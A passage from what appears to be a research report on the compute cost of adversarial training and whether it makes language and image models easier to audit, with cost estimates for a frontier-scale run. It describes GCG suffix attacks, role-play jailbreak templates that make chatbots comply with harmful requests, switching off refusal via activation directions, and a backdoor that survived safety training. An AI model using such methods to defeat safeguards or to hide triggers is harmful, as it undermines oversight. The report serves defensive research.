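The differences all favour the penalty, but with so few participants they could be due to chance. The p-values for how often people found the mistakes unreasonable were 0.07 and 0.08. A mistake counted as reasonable if a participant listed the network's prediction or found the picture unrecognisable, so some of the reasonable mistakes were on pictures that the attack had ruined. The study also didn't include adversarially trained networks, so it doesn't show whether the penalty works as well as adversarial training.

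Ross and Doshi-Velez compared gradients by eye and thought that the penalty made them much more interpretable than adversarial training did. But their adversarial training used a single large step, which is prone to collapse, so it may have been a weak comparison. Networks trained with the penalty were much worse at resisting attacks designed for them than attacks designed for other networks.

The penalty did worse on larger photographs. Gong and colleagues trained EfficientNet classifiers on ten classes from ImageNet and found that adversarial training produced clean saliency maps but a direct penalty did not. They blame this on the difficulty of optimising a loss that contains gradients. The penalty may therefore be a bad way to train a large network even if the approximation is sound. Neither study tried the penalty on text.

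In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020) trained networks to have interpretable gradients. This made the networks more robust, which supports the idea that interpretability and robustness are connected. But it doesn't make training cheaper, because the interpretable gradients have to come from a network that has already been adversarially trained.

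### Cheaper attacks on language models

For language models, embedding attacks and latent adversarial training already need less compute than R2D2, since both avoid the search for real tokens that makes it so compute-intensive. Neither seems to sacrifice robustness to attacks made of real text. He et al. trained language models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then used GCG to find strings of tokens that reversed the answer when added to the end of a review. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

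| Training method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Pythia 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| R2D2 (real text) | 58% | 35% | 19% |
| Embedding attack | 8% | 35% | 19% |
| Latent attack, 8 steps | 2% | 10% | 14% |

R2D2 might have done better with more rounds of training, but that would have made it even more expensive. A chatbot might not benefit as much, because writing text is a much broader task than choosing between two answers.

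The attack still uses most of the compute in latent adversarial training, about two thirds when it runs for eight steps. He et al. reduced the total in two ways. First, they froze all the model's weights and trained a small added module that adjusts the activations at one layer, within a 64-dimensional space. In Llama, this module has 0.0066% as many parameters as the model. Training it takes less compute because the backward pass can skip computing gradients for the frozen weights and stop at the module.

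The other is to generate the attack on a smaller copy of the model. The program multiplies each neuron's activation by its gradient to estimate how much the neuron affects the loss, and removes the quarter of neurons that affect it least. It finds the attack on this copy, then applies it to the full model. In tests on Pythia with the small module in place, removing a quarter of the neurons this way cut the compute for a training step by about 20% and raised the success rate of GCG attacks from 26% to 33%. Removing half raised it to 89%, because attacks found on the copy no longer worked well on the full model. The choice of neurons is just as important, since removing a random quarter raised the success rate to 95%.

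Together, the two changes cut the number of operations by 29.6% on average. The reduction was 41% for Qwen but only 16% for Llama, the largest of the three models. Measured training time fell by 32% on Pythia and 13% on Qwen. The models also lost some robustness, as GCG's success rate rose from 2% to 15% on Llama, from 10% to 26% on Qwen and from 14% to 33% on Pythia.

The small module makes little sense for auditing, though it can make a model harder to fool. It leaves the weights of every neuron and attention head unchanged, so they are as hard for an auditor to interpret as before. On ordinary text, the activations before the module don't change either.

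The cut-down copy avoids this problem because the full model could still train all its weights. The layers of neurons hold about two thirds of a model's parameters, so removing a quarter of the neurons cuts the compute for each attack step by about a sixth. In the GPT-2 recipe, that would lower M from 8.7 to about 7.6, which doesn't change the order of magnitude. The developer would also have to rebuild the copy from time to time as the model changed.

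### Adversarial training only at the end

A developer can save far more compute by training a model in the ordinary way and then adding a short adversarial stage. If that stage uses a fraction f of the original number of tokens, it adds f × M times the compute of the ordinary run. With an M of 8.7, a 1% stage adds about 9%, a 5% stage adds 43%, and a 10% stage adds 87%, while adversarial training from the start would add 770%.

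Further adversarial training of an existing model has the best evidence of helping auditors among the shortcuts for language models. Elimadi trained GPT-2 this way for a billion tokens, and the resulting robust model had fewer active features and smaller high-faithfulness circuits.

A billion tokens isn't necessarily "short", though. It is about eight tokens for each of GPT-2 Small's parameters, and with the attacks included, training on them took nearly as much compute as ordinary training on 8.7 billion tokens. Elimadi didn't vary the length of the stage, so it is unclear whether a tenth as many tokens would have been enough, or ten times as many would have produced a much tidier model. Elimadi also didn't compare the result with a model trained adversarially from scratch. A model that has already learned to rely on many weak connections may keep some that it would never have formed if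 it had been attacked from the start of training.

Elimadi's program saved the model every 250 updates during a run of 1,908 updates. Fitting SAEs and measuring circuits at each checkpoint would show how quickly the benefit appears. This could answer part of the question at low cost, because it requires no further adversarial training.

A short stage also makes the other shortcuts less attractive. One-step training on clean and attacked text has an M of 2.7, so a stage lasting 1% of the run would add about 3% to the total instead of 9%. Few developers would risk catastrophic overfitting to save 6% of a training run, but they might if the stage had to be 10% of the run, because the saving would then be 60%. One-step training might also be safer in a short stage, because collapses often come late. The one-step run that Elimadi abandoned can't show whether this is true, because it was a long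 run from scratch.

It is also hard to choose when to run the stage. If it comes before assistant training, that training may undo some of its effect. If it comes last, it has to preserve everything the model learned as an assistant, and ordinary web text would no longer be suitable to train on.

### Do the internals become tidier too?

Gong and colleagues made the most direct comparison of cheap and expensive training. They trained the same kind of classifier with a one-step attack, a seven-step attack and the free method, then judged the saliency maps by eye from a small number of pictures. They found the one-step and seven-step maps about equally good and the free method's slightly worse, so they recommend either of the first two methods when the aim is interpretation.

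Their measurements for one-step training are more informative but somewhat less encouraging. They scored each map for sparsity, with a higher score meaning that fewer pixels hold most of the gradient. To test whether the maps picked out pixels that mattered, they removed the highest-ranked pixels from the images and retrained a classifier, did the same with the lowest-ranked pixels, and took the difference in accuracy.

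| Budget ε | Sparsity of the map | Difference in accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 46.5 | 1.81 points | 89.0% |
| 0.01 | 56.7 | 2.95 points | 90.5% |
| 0.05 | 62.0 | 2.12 points | 84.1% |
| 0.10 | 65.5 | 1.97 points | 78.9% |

The smallest budget, which allows a change of less than one level out of 255, improved all three figures. Larger budgets made the maps even sparser, but hardly better than an ordinary network's at identifying important pixels. An auditor who judged these networks by how clean their maps look would therefore choose the wrong budget.

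A second experiment used photographs of birds and records of where experts looked when identifying them. In the ordinary network, 33% of the most salient pixels fell where the experts had looked most. A standard form of adversarial training left this share between 32% and 34%. It rose to 51% only when Gong and colleagues used the experts' gaze to decide which pixels the attack should target, and accuracy on unaltered photographs then fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. Robustness alone may not be enough to make a network use the same evidence as people.

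Shafahi and colleagues altered nine pictures to fool a network made with free training, allowing much larger changes than those used in training. The altered pictures began to look like the class that the network mistook them for, as they do with PGD-trained networks. This suggests that free training produces similar gradients, but nine pictures are too few to reveal a modest loss of quality.

None of these image studies looked at the computation between input and output, which is what SAE and circuit measurements examine. He and colleagues didn't measure interpretability either. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* found that latent adversarial training concentrated the difference between Llama 2's activations on harmful and harmless requests in two main directions. An auditor might find such a compact representation easier to monitor, but it also made refusal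 easier to switch off for an attacker who could find those directions in the trained model.

The table below summarizes the methods. The robustness figures come from different models and attacks, so only figures from the same test can be compared.

| Method | M | Robustness kept | Evidence on interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, seven steps | 5.7 | 50.7% on CIFAR-10 | Clean saliency maps |
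| Free, m = 8 | 1, or 8 if the model still sees all its text | 46.2% on CIFAR-10 | Saliency maps slightly worse than PGD's, judged by eye |
| One step, random start | 1.7 | 46.1% on CIFAR-10, with a risk of collapse | One-step saliency maps about equal to PGD's, judged by eye |
| One step with gradient alignment | About 5 to 7 | Avoids collapse at budgets up to 16 out of 255 | Not tested in the studies above |
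| Gradient penalty | 2 | Good against transferred attacks, weaker against direct ones | Favourable but inconclusive test with 11 people; poor maps on photographs |
| Latent attack, eight steps | 7.2 | GCG succeeds 2% of the time on Llama, down from 97% | Refusal concentrated in fewer directions |
| Latent attack with small module and cut-down copy | 6.1 | GCG succeeds 15% of the time on Llama | Not measured by He and colleagues |
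| Embedding attack, ten steps, final stage only | 8.7 during the stage; adds 9% overall if the stage is 1% | Attack raises GPT-2's loss by 0.36, down from 1.64 | Fewer active features and smaller high-faithfulness circuits |

Filling some of the gaps would take little compute. Wong and colleagues can train a robust CIFAR-10 classifier in six minutes, so a researcher could train dozens by each method, match them for robust accuracy and compare the errors of SAEs fitted to them. For language models, repeating Elimadi's billion-token adversarial stage with one attack step would take less than a third of the original compute. If the one-step model avoided collapse and its circuits were as small as the original model's, even a fairly long adversarial stage would be affordable.

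## Do the costs fall as models grow?

The cost multiplier M doesn't depend on model size, but costs could still fall with scale if larger models needed fewer attacked examples to become robust or lost less of their ordinary performance. Researchers have looked for such trends by training models of many sizes and fitting a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts a result from model size and the amount of data or compute.

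### A scaling law for small pictures

Bartoldson and colleagues based their scaling law on 238 training runs on CIFAR-10. Most used networks with 6 to 316 million parameters and 5 to 100 million synthetic pictures. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures, the loss, which combines performance on clean and attacked pictures, is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow. E is the loss that remains however large both become. For perfect synthetic pictures, the fitted values are A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B = 9.89, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48. With the best picture generator in the study, E is about 0.56 and B about 7.5.

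The paper's record network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images. Its three loss terms are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56, which add up to a loss of 0.70. The paper's linear formula for robust accuracy, roughly 1.26 − 0.75L, where L is the loss, gives about 74%. The network's measured robust accuracy was 73.7%.

Most of the remaining loss is therefore in E, which scaling can't reduce, and the other two terms shrink slowly. Halving both would require a network 18 times as large and a dataset 20 times as large, which takes about 370 times the compute, and would raise robust accuracy by about five points. Under the same formula, robust accuracy would level off near 90% with unlimited parameters and unlimited perfect pictures, and at about 84% with the pictures the researchers had.

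Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited data. That is several hundred million times the compute of their record run, and would take 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips about 3,000 years. They conclude that progress will have to come from better algorithms and network designs.

People don't reach 100% on this test either. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the record network. Assuming they would have classified all the other pictures correctly, their average accuracy was 90.5%, close to the plateau that the scaling law predicts. The team judged 727 of the pictures to be invalid because the attack had changed them so much that the original label no longer fitted. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label. For example,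 an attack could make a picture of a horse look like another animal to both the network and the people.

Those shared mistakes are mildly encouraging for auditors, since they suggest that a very robust network responds to some of the same things people do. But three researchers are a small sample, and they looked only at pictures that had fooled this one network, so there is no comparison with an ordinary network.

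The scaling law also implies that a developer can reach the same loss with a smaller network by training it on more images. Halving the size of the network adds only about 10% to the compute. If smaller networks are easier to audit, a developer could help auditors with little extra compute, at least on CIFAR-10.

### Larger pictures and flatter curves

An earlier study found even less benefit from compute. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 classifiers on CIFAR-10, varying the size of the network, the number of attack steps, the loss and the length of training. They took the best classifier at each level of compute and fitted

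robust accuracy = C × (compute)^0.01

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times as much compute multiplies accuracy by about 1.02, so a classifier with 60% accuracy would rise to a little over 61%. Electricity use grew almost in proportion to compute.

Debenedetti and colleagues' curve is so flat partly because they had little data. They added at most one million synthetic images, while Bartoldson and colleagues used hundreds of millions. Debenedetti and colleagues found that compute helped more when they included the synthetic images, and that network size then mattered more. A developer who scales up the network without adding data should therefore expect a smaller gain than the later scaling law predicts.

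They also had trouble reproducing earlier work. One published recipe had reached 63.6% robust accuracy, but their version reached only 59.9%, and careful checks of the code and settings didn't explain why. By their fitted law, closing that gap with compute alone would take several hundred times as much. Small details of the training recipe can evidently matter more than a very large increase in scale, so trends across studies are hard to interpret. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) similarly found, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, that minor changes to a network's design had a significant effect on robustness for larger photographs. One such change was using a few convolutional layers to process the picture at the start.

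Scale has brought larger gains on ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained image transformers on DataComp-1B, which contains more than a billion images from the web. Their method, AdvXL, raised the record for robust accuracy by 11 to 14 points, depending on how the size of the perturbation is measured. Their largest network, ViT-g, has 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy, compared with 78.8% and 62.1% for the robust Swin-L classifier described earlier.

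To reduce the compute needed, Wang and colleagues did most of the training on small versions of the pictures. The network first processed 5.12 billion pictures of 84 by 84 pixels, which have about a seventh as many pixels as the usual 224 by 224. It then processed 38.4 million at the usual size and 6.4 million larger ones. The attacks took only two or three steps, which gives an M of about 2.3 to 3 if training uses only attacked pictures. Each adversarial step therefore took less compute in this case, but because of the training method rather than the network's size.

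It is hard to say how much of the gain came from the larger networks. Wang and colleagues trained the somewhat smaller ViT-H on the same images, and it matched ViT-g's clean accuracy and reached 69.8% robust accuracy, only 1.2 points below ViT-g. This suggests that the data and training method were the main causes of the gain. The comparison also doesn't include a ViT-g trained normally on the same data, so it doesn't show how much adversarial training lowered clean accuracy.

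A more recent result looks more favourable to larger models, but it measures something else. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models and found that the share of successful attacks fell by 13.4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, but by only 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training data. Larger models usually have more training data too, and when the researchers separated the two effects, size accounted for 12.5 points and data for 0.5.

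Their "attacks" included altered colours, blur, noise, shapes laid over the picture, and drawings or other artistic versions of an object. None was computed from the gradients of the model under test. A large model can cope well with a blurred or partly covered fox and still fail when PGD searches for the worst change to each pixel. The 36 models also weren't trained to resist attack, so the trend doesn't show what adversarial training would cost. Zimmerli and colleagues say that gradient-based attacks remain to be tested.

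Three copies of ResNet-50 fine-tuned on pictures covered with geometric masks became robust to masks of new shapes but not to masks of new colours. Robustness often extends only to attacks similar to those used in training, and this also happens in language models.

### Fewer examples but more compute

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on language models. It covers two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters after conversion into classifiers) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). Most of the tests were simple choices between two answers, such as whether an email is spam or which of two words is longer. The main attack, GCG, added ten tokens to the end of the text. An attack counted as successful only if the model had answered correctly before it.

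Size alone did not reliably protect models from attack. In the film review task, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In the spam task, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. In a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no apparent difference.

They then trained the models adversarially in rounds, using Pythia models of every size and Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters. In each round, they attacked 200 examples using the current model and added them to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the clean data. At most 800 of these were attacked examples, and the selection favoured those that were recent or that the model still got wrong. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to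 under 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of all sizes.

Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness, but they needed more compute in total because attacking and training on each example takes more compute when the model is larger. A model with ten times as many parameters needs about ten times the compute per example. If it needs only 40% as many examples, it still uses about four times as much compute overall.

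That factor of four is close to the measured trend. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the data that Howe and colleagues had published for eight Pythia sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The compute needed to bring the attack's success rate down to 10%, without losing more than two points of clean accuracy, grew as

compute ∝ N^0.60

with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large therefore needs between 2.6 and 6 times as much adversarial training compute, with 4 as the best estimate.

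For a developer, the ratio of adversarial training compute to pretraining compute matters more. All the Pythia models trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so a model ten times as large took ten times the compute to pretrain. If adversarial training takes four times the compute for the larger model, the ratio falls by 60%. Developers of frontier models usually increase data as well as parameters. If they increase both tenfold, pretraining takes 100 times the compute, and the ratio falls by 96% if adversarial training still takes four times as much.

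That would greatly reduce the budget, but there are several reasons not to rely on it. The first is that the attacks strengthened faster per round for larger models. The attack grew from 8 to 64 search steps over the course of training, and Howe and colleagues planned only 5 rounds for the largest model and up to 60 for the smallest. By its fifth round, the largest model was training on 64-step attacks, while the smallest was still training on attacks of about 13 steps. Some of the apparent efficiency of large models may come from this difference. Canale also notes that the recipe changed with model size.

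Fits to small models can also underestimate how fast the compute needed grows with model size. Suppose that this compute is the sum of a part that grows as 10n^0.5 and a part that grows as n, where n is the model's size relative to the smallest one. The total grows with an exponent of about 0.55 at n = 1, where the first part dominates, and about 0.95 at n = 10,000, where the second does. Canale proves that the exponent rises with n for any sum of such power laws, so a trend measured on small models underestimates the exponent for large ones. Canale makes no claim about current frontier models.

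The tasks are another problem. Recognising spam is the same task for every model, so it makes sense that a more capable model needs fewer examples to learn to do it robustly. A developer who wanted to help auditors would instead use general text and try to make everything the model has learned more robust. A larger model has learned more, so it could need more adversarial training.

The models may also have learned only a narrow defence. Training against tokens added at the end of a text gave larger models good protection when the attack inserted its tokens 90% of the way through, but it did not reliably protect models of any size when the tokens came at the beginning. A classifier can resist the original attack by learning to ignore nonsense near the end, which would do little to make the rest of its internals easier to audit. That defence wouldn't work against the embedding attack used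 on GPT-2, which can change every token.

Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved during adversarial training, in both large and small models. But the tasks were mostly easy, and the attack only added tokens to the original email or review, so a model could ignore the additions without losing useful information. GPT-2's drop in performance at comparing years may better indicate what happens when an attack blurs the meaning of every token.

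### Comparing attack and defence

Howe and colleagues also asked whether attackers or defenders gain more from extra compute. For each model, they plotted the compute an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time against the compute used for adversarial training. Both axes were logarithmic, so the slope shows how fast the attacker's compute must grow relative to the defender's. If the defender doubles its compute, the attacker must also double its compute when the slope is 1, but needs only about 1.4 times as much when the slope is 0.5.

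The slope was below 1 for every model size studied, so an attacker who matches the defender's spending will succeed more often as both spend more. But the lines for larger models started at a point more favorable to the defender. The researchers suggest that if this trend continued, a large enough model could cost more to attack than to defend.

This matters a great deal to a company that wants to stop misuse, but much less to an auditor, who doesn't have to outspend attackers. Adversarial training could make a model's features easier to read long before it made attacks too expensive to carry out, and it could keep making attacks more expensive after the features had stopped getting easier to read.

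The trend with model size depends heavily on the attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured the compute needed to make Qwen2.5 chatbots comply with half of a set of harmful requests. From the 0.5-billion to the 7-billion-parameter model, that compute rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for an attack that puts the request into ready-made templates that disguise it, such as a role-play. Most of the 20-fold increase reflects the extra compute needed to run the larger model, which has about 15 times as many parameters. The researchers did not adversarially train these models, so their results describe the compute an attacker needs, not what a developer would need for adversarial training.

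They also compared versions of one eight-billion-parameter model from successive stages of assistant training. The version from the first stage resisted all three attacks better than the later versions. None of these stages involved adversarial training, but the result suggests that if a developer runs an adversarial stage first, the assistant training that follows could weaken the resistance it produced.

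A developer might also get some robustness by spending more compute when the model answers instead of during training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that this can work well if training has already prepared the model to apply its safety instructions to attacked inputs. But extra thinking time doesn't change the weights, so an auditor would still have to interpret the same network.

### Would the benefit to auditors grow too?

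The curves above are all for robustness, and none of the scaling studies measured how adversarial training's effect on interpretability changes with model size. A developer needs that measurement, such as the reduction in circuit size at each model size, to decide whether adversarial training is worth more or less on a larger model. Elimadi's experiment covers one size of GPT-2, and Gorton and Lewis fitted their SAEs to one size of ResNet. Bereska and colleagues come closest, since they compared image networks of different widths.

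The robustness curves can't replace the missing curve, because training can scale very differently depending on its goal. Canale also fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters to correct various kinds of bad answers, and measured how the compute needed grew with model size. The last column is calculated from the exponents.

| Goal of training | Exponent | Compute needed if the model is ten times as large |
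|---|---|---|
| Correct false answers | −0.05 | 0.9 times |
| Correct stated risky inclinations | 0.48 | 3 times |
| Resist GCG (Pythia) | 0.60 | 4 times |
| Stop agreeing with users who are wrong | 0.89 | 8 times |

The last exponent is too uncertain to show whether this cost grows more slowly than the model. In any case, the way cost scales for one of these goals would be a poor guide to how it scales for another, and a worse guide for readable internals, which differ more from all of these goals than the goals differ from each other.

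The same experiments included a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger switches on. When the trainers knew the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the backdoor. When they didn't, the backdoor survived safety training at four of the five model sizes tested. A flaw can therefore be much easier to remove once it has been found, which is a reason to audit large models however the cost of robustness changes.

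The benefit could plausibly shrink as models grow. A larger model might have enough spare capacity to gain features, as some of Bereska and colleagues' wider networks did, which would give an auditor more to examine. Howe and colleagues suspect that larger models use more sophisticated methods to resist attacks, and those methods could be harder to understand. If a large model becomes robust after a few hundred examples, its weights may have changed very little, and most of its weak connections could remain. A developer who stopped training as soon as the model passed a robustness test would save compute but might get almost none of the auditing benefit.

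The benefit could also grow with model size. Adversarial training seemed to make GPT-2 rely less on large numbers of weak connections. A larger model has many more connections, so adversarial training may have more to remove. Wider image networks also lost less clean accuracy at the same ε. If that holds for language models, a developer could use a larger ε on a frontier model for the same loss of performance. On GPT-2, a larger ε meant fewer active features.

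The Pythia models would be good for testing this because they saw the same data in the same order and differ mainly in size. Researchers could repeat Elimadi's billion-token stage on five of them, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, training an ordinary and a robust version of each. If operations are counted as they were for GPT-2, the ten runs would take about 2.6 × 10²⁰ in total, less than a fifth of what Bartoldson and colleagues used for their record CIFAR-10 classifier. Fitting SAEs and tracing circuits would add to this total.

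Researchers would need to compare models of different sizes in two ways. Giving every model the same number of attacked tokens would show whether size changes how adversarial training affects their internals. Stopping each model at the same level of robustness would show whether the savings that larger models seem to offer make them harder to audit.

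## What would it cost to apply to a frontier model?

Adversarial training throughout pretraining would raise the cost of training a model like xAI's Grok 4 from about $490 million to about $2.4 billion. Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a language model learns to predict text. Adding an adversarial stage after ordinary pretraining, on 1% as many tokens, would cost about $21 million. Several inputs to these estimates are uncertain, especially how long the added stage would have to be.

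### A baseline run

Developers rarely publish what a model cost to train, so most figures are outside estimates. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It estimates that the run took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which comes to $490 million at a rental price of about $2 per chip-hour. These estimates rest on public statements by xAI, Grok 4's developer, which Epoch AI warns are often vague.

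The bill may well have been higher. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars with the formula

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

where peak speed is in operations per second and utilisation is the share of that speed a program actually reaches. The Grok 4 estimates imply a utilisation of 57% for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. Denain and Wu assume only 15% to 35% for pretraining, though on a version of the chip with slower connections. At 35%, the same run would cost about $800 million.

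More recent models could be much cheaper or much more expensive. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, relays Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A reply points out that the largest Claude models may still have taken more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and training costs grow 3.5-fold. If both trends had continued from Grok 4's release in July 2025, a frontier run in December 2026 would take about 5 × 10²⁷ operations and cost $2.9 billion. Jeetu Patel, president of Cisco, gives a range of $3 billion to $5 billion in Wallstreetcn's *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*, but Cisco sells equipment to data centres and Patel gives no calculation. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026, and the most expensive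 known run was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Grok 4 is therefore a reasonable middle case.

Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. In this phase the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. TBPN Digest (2025), a news summary, reports that xAI spent equally on the two phases for Grok 4. It is a weak source, but better figures for a frontier model are hard to find.

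| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training bill | $490 million |
| Pretraining's share of the bill | Half, or $245 million |
| Pretraining compute | 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations |
| Parameters used for each token | 1 trillion |
| Pretraining tokens | 42 trillion |
| Attack steps (K) | 10 |
| Losses trained on | Clean and attacked |
| Cost multiplier (M) | 8.7 |

The parameter count is a round number for illustration, and the token count is calculated from it using the 6ND rule. The budget assumes that adversarial training uses chips as efficiently as ordinary training, which is probably somewhat optimistic.

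### Three plans

Adversarial training throughout pretraining raises the cost of pretraining by a factor of 8.7, from $245 million to $2.1 billion. Reinforcement learning still costs $245 million, so the total is $2.4 billion, 4.8 times what it would be without adversarial training.

Adding an adversarial stage after ordinary pretraining increases the cost by f × M times the pretraining bill, where f is the stage's share of the pretraining tokens. On the assumptions above, a 1% stage would cover about 420 billion tokens and add $21 million, while a 0.1% stage would cover about 42 billion tokens and add $2 million.

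The number of attack steps changes all three totals:

| Attack steps (K) | M | Total bill, adversarial throughout pretraining | Added by a 1% stage | Added by a 0.1% stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | $0.9 billion | $6.5 million | $0.7 million |
| 3 | 4.0 | $1.2 billion | $10 million | $1.0 million |
| 5 | 5.3 | $1.6 billion | $13 million | $1.3 million |
| 10 | 8.7 | $2.4 billion | $21 million | $2.1 million |
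| 20 | 15.3 | $4.0 billion | $38 million | $3.8 million |

Each extra attack step costs another $163 million if the attack runs throughout pretraining, but only $1.6 million in a 1% stage.

The totals also scale with the baseline. They would be a fifth as large for a run of 10²⁶ operations. They would be about six times as large for the $2.9 billion run that the trend implies, with adversarial pretraining costing $14 billion and the 1% stage costing $125 million.

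Leading developers could afford any of the three plans for a run the size of Grok 4. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The extra $1.9 billion for adversarial pretraining equals about 17 days of that spending, and the $21 million stage less than five hours. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. But these budgets also pay for serving customers, and the chips already have other uses.

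The final run is also a small part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to work such as experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. If the final run were a tenth of the total, a developer that spent $490 million on it would spend another $4.4 billion on this other work. If adversarial pretraining meant redesigning the training recipe, and a tenth of the other work had to use adversarial training too, that would add $3.4 billion, more than adversarial training would add to the final run itself. A short adversarial stage at the end of training should need far fewer experiments, because it doesn't change the pretraining recipe.

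### How many months behind?

A developer with a fixed compute budget could still train adversarially throughout pretraining, but only by training a smaller model or using less text. The pretraining run would then be equivalent in size to an ordinary one with 1/8.7 of the compute. With training compute growing fivefold each year, the industry covers that distance in

12 × ln(8.7) / ln(5) ≈ 16 months

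Epoch AI's uncertainty range for the growth rate is four to six times a year, which gives a gap of 14 to 19 months. With one attack step, the gap would be about seven months. The model would still benefit from current data and training methods, so it would probably be better than frontier models from 16 months earlier.

The gap would be longer if growth slowed. Epoch AI expects that the top developers may use a much larger share of the world's AI compute within a few years, which would tie growth in their compute more closely to chip production. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that rate, growing by the same factor of 8.7 would take 28 months.

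### Reinforcement learning does not fit the formula

The budget leaves reinforcement learning (RL) unchanged, although RL is a large part of training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift since GPT-4 from scaling up pretraining to adding large amounts of RL afterwards.

M applies to training on a fixed text. The text contains the correct next token, so the attack can compute a loss and use its gradient to raise it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer, which may run to thousands of tokens, and often gets a score only at the end. If an attack alters the embeddings of the question, the model may write a different answer, which would need a new score. Choosing each token is also a discrete step, so no ordinary gradient runs from the score back to the question. The program could estimate this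 gradient by sampling many answers, but it would have to do so again for each attack step.

A simpler method would let the model write its answer undisturbed and attack only the training step that follows. Writing takes about 2 operations per parameter per token and training takes 6, so an ordinary step takes 8. With ten attack steps and two losses, an adversarial step takes 2 for writing and 52 for the rest. The total of 54 is 6.75 times as many as an ordinary step. The ratio in chip time would be lower, because writing uses chips less efficiently than training does. If each operation takes six times as long during writing as during training, the ratio falls to about 3.6. At that ratio, using this method for the whole $245 million of reinforcement learning would add roughly $630 million.

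It is unclear how much this spending would help an auditor, because the evidence that adversarial training makes a model's internals tidier comes from training on fixed data. A developer might reasonably use adversarial training only during pretraining, but the reinforcement learning that follows could undo some of the effect. Nobody has measured whether a robust model's circuits stay smaller after reinforcement learning.

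How often the developer has to pay for adversarial training depends on whether its benefit survives reinforcement learning. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If the benefit survives, one adversarial stage on such a model could serve several releases; otherwise the developer would need a new stage for each release.

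A stage after reinforcement learning could still use fixed text. The developer could record the finished model's answers and the probabilities it gave each token, then train the model to reproduce those probabilities under attack. Recording them takes one extra forward pass, which raises M from 8.7 to 9. This would avoid the problem of later training, but the recorded answers would have to cover everything the developer wanted the model to keep doing well.

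### The price of lost performance

A developer can express a loss of ordinary performance as the extra compute needed to make up for it. Suppose the loss on ordinary text follows a scaling law of the form

L = E + k · C^(−γ)

where C is the pretraining compute, k is a constant, and E is again the part of the loss that scaling can't reduce. If adversarial training raises the removable part by a fraction d, the developer has to multiply the compute by (1 + d)^(1/γ) to get back to the original loss. The exponent γ is small, so a slight increase in loss takes a lot of compute to reverse. With γ at 0.15, which is roughly what published fits for language models imply, the results are:

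| Increase in removable loss | Extra pretraining compute to offset it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | $17 million |
| 5% | 38% | $94 million |
| 10% | 89% | $218 million |

A 1% increase would therefore cost almost as much as the whole 1% adversarial stage. If γ were 0.10, offsetting it would take about 10% more compute instead of 7%.

Elimadi's GPT-2 experiment could provide a first value for d. Elimadi must have measured each model's loss on clean text to calculate how much an attack raised the loss, so comparing the clean losses of the seven models would take no new training.

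A single average can hide a large loss on one kind of work, such as comparing years, which GPT-2 got worse at. The average also describes the model before reinforcement learning. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes next. Reinforcement learning might repair the damage from adversarial training, or it might be less effective because of that damage.

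### The price of delay

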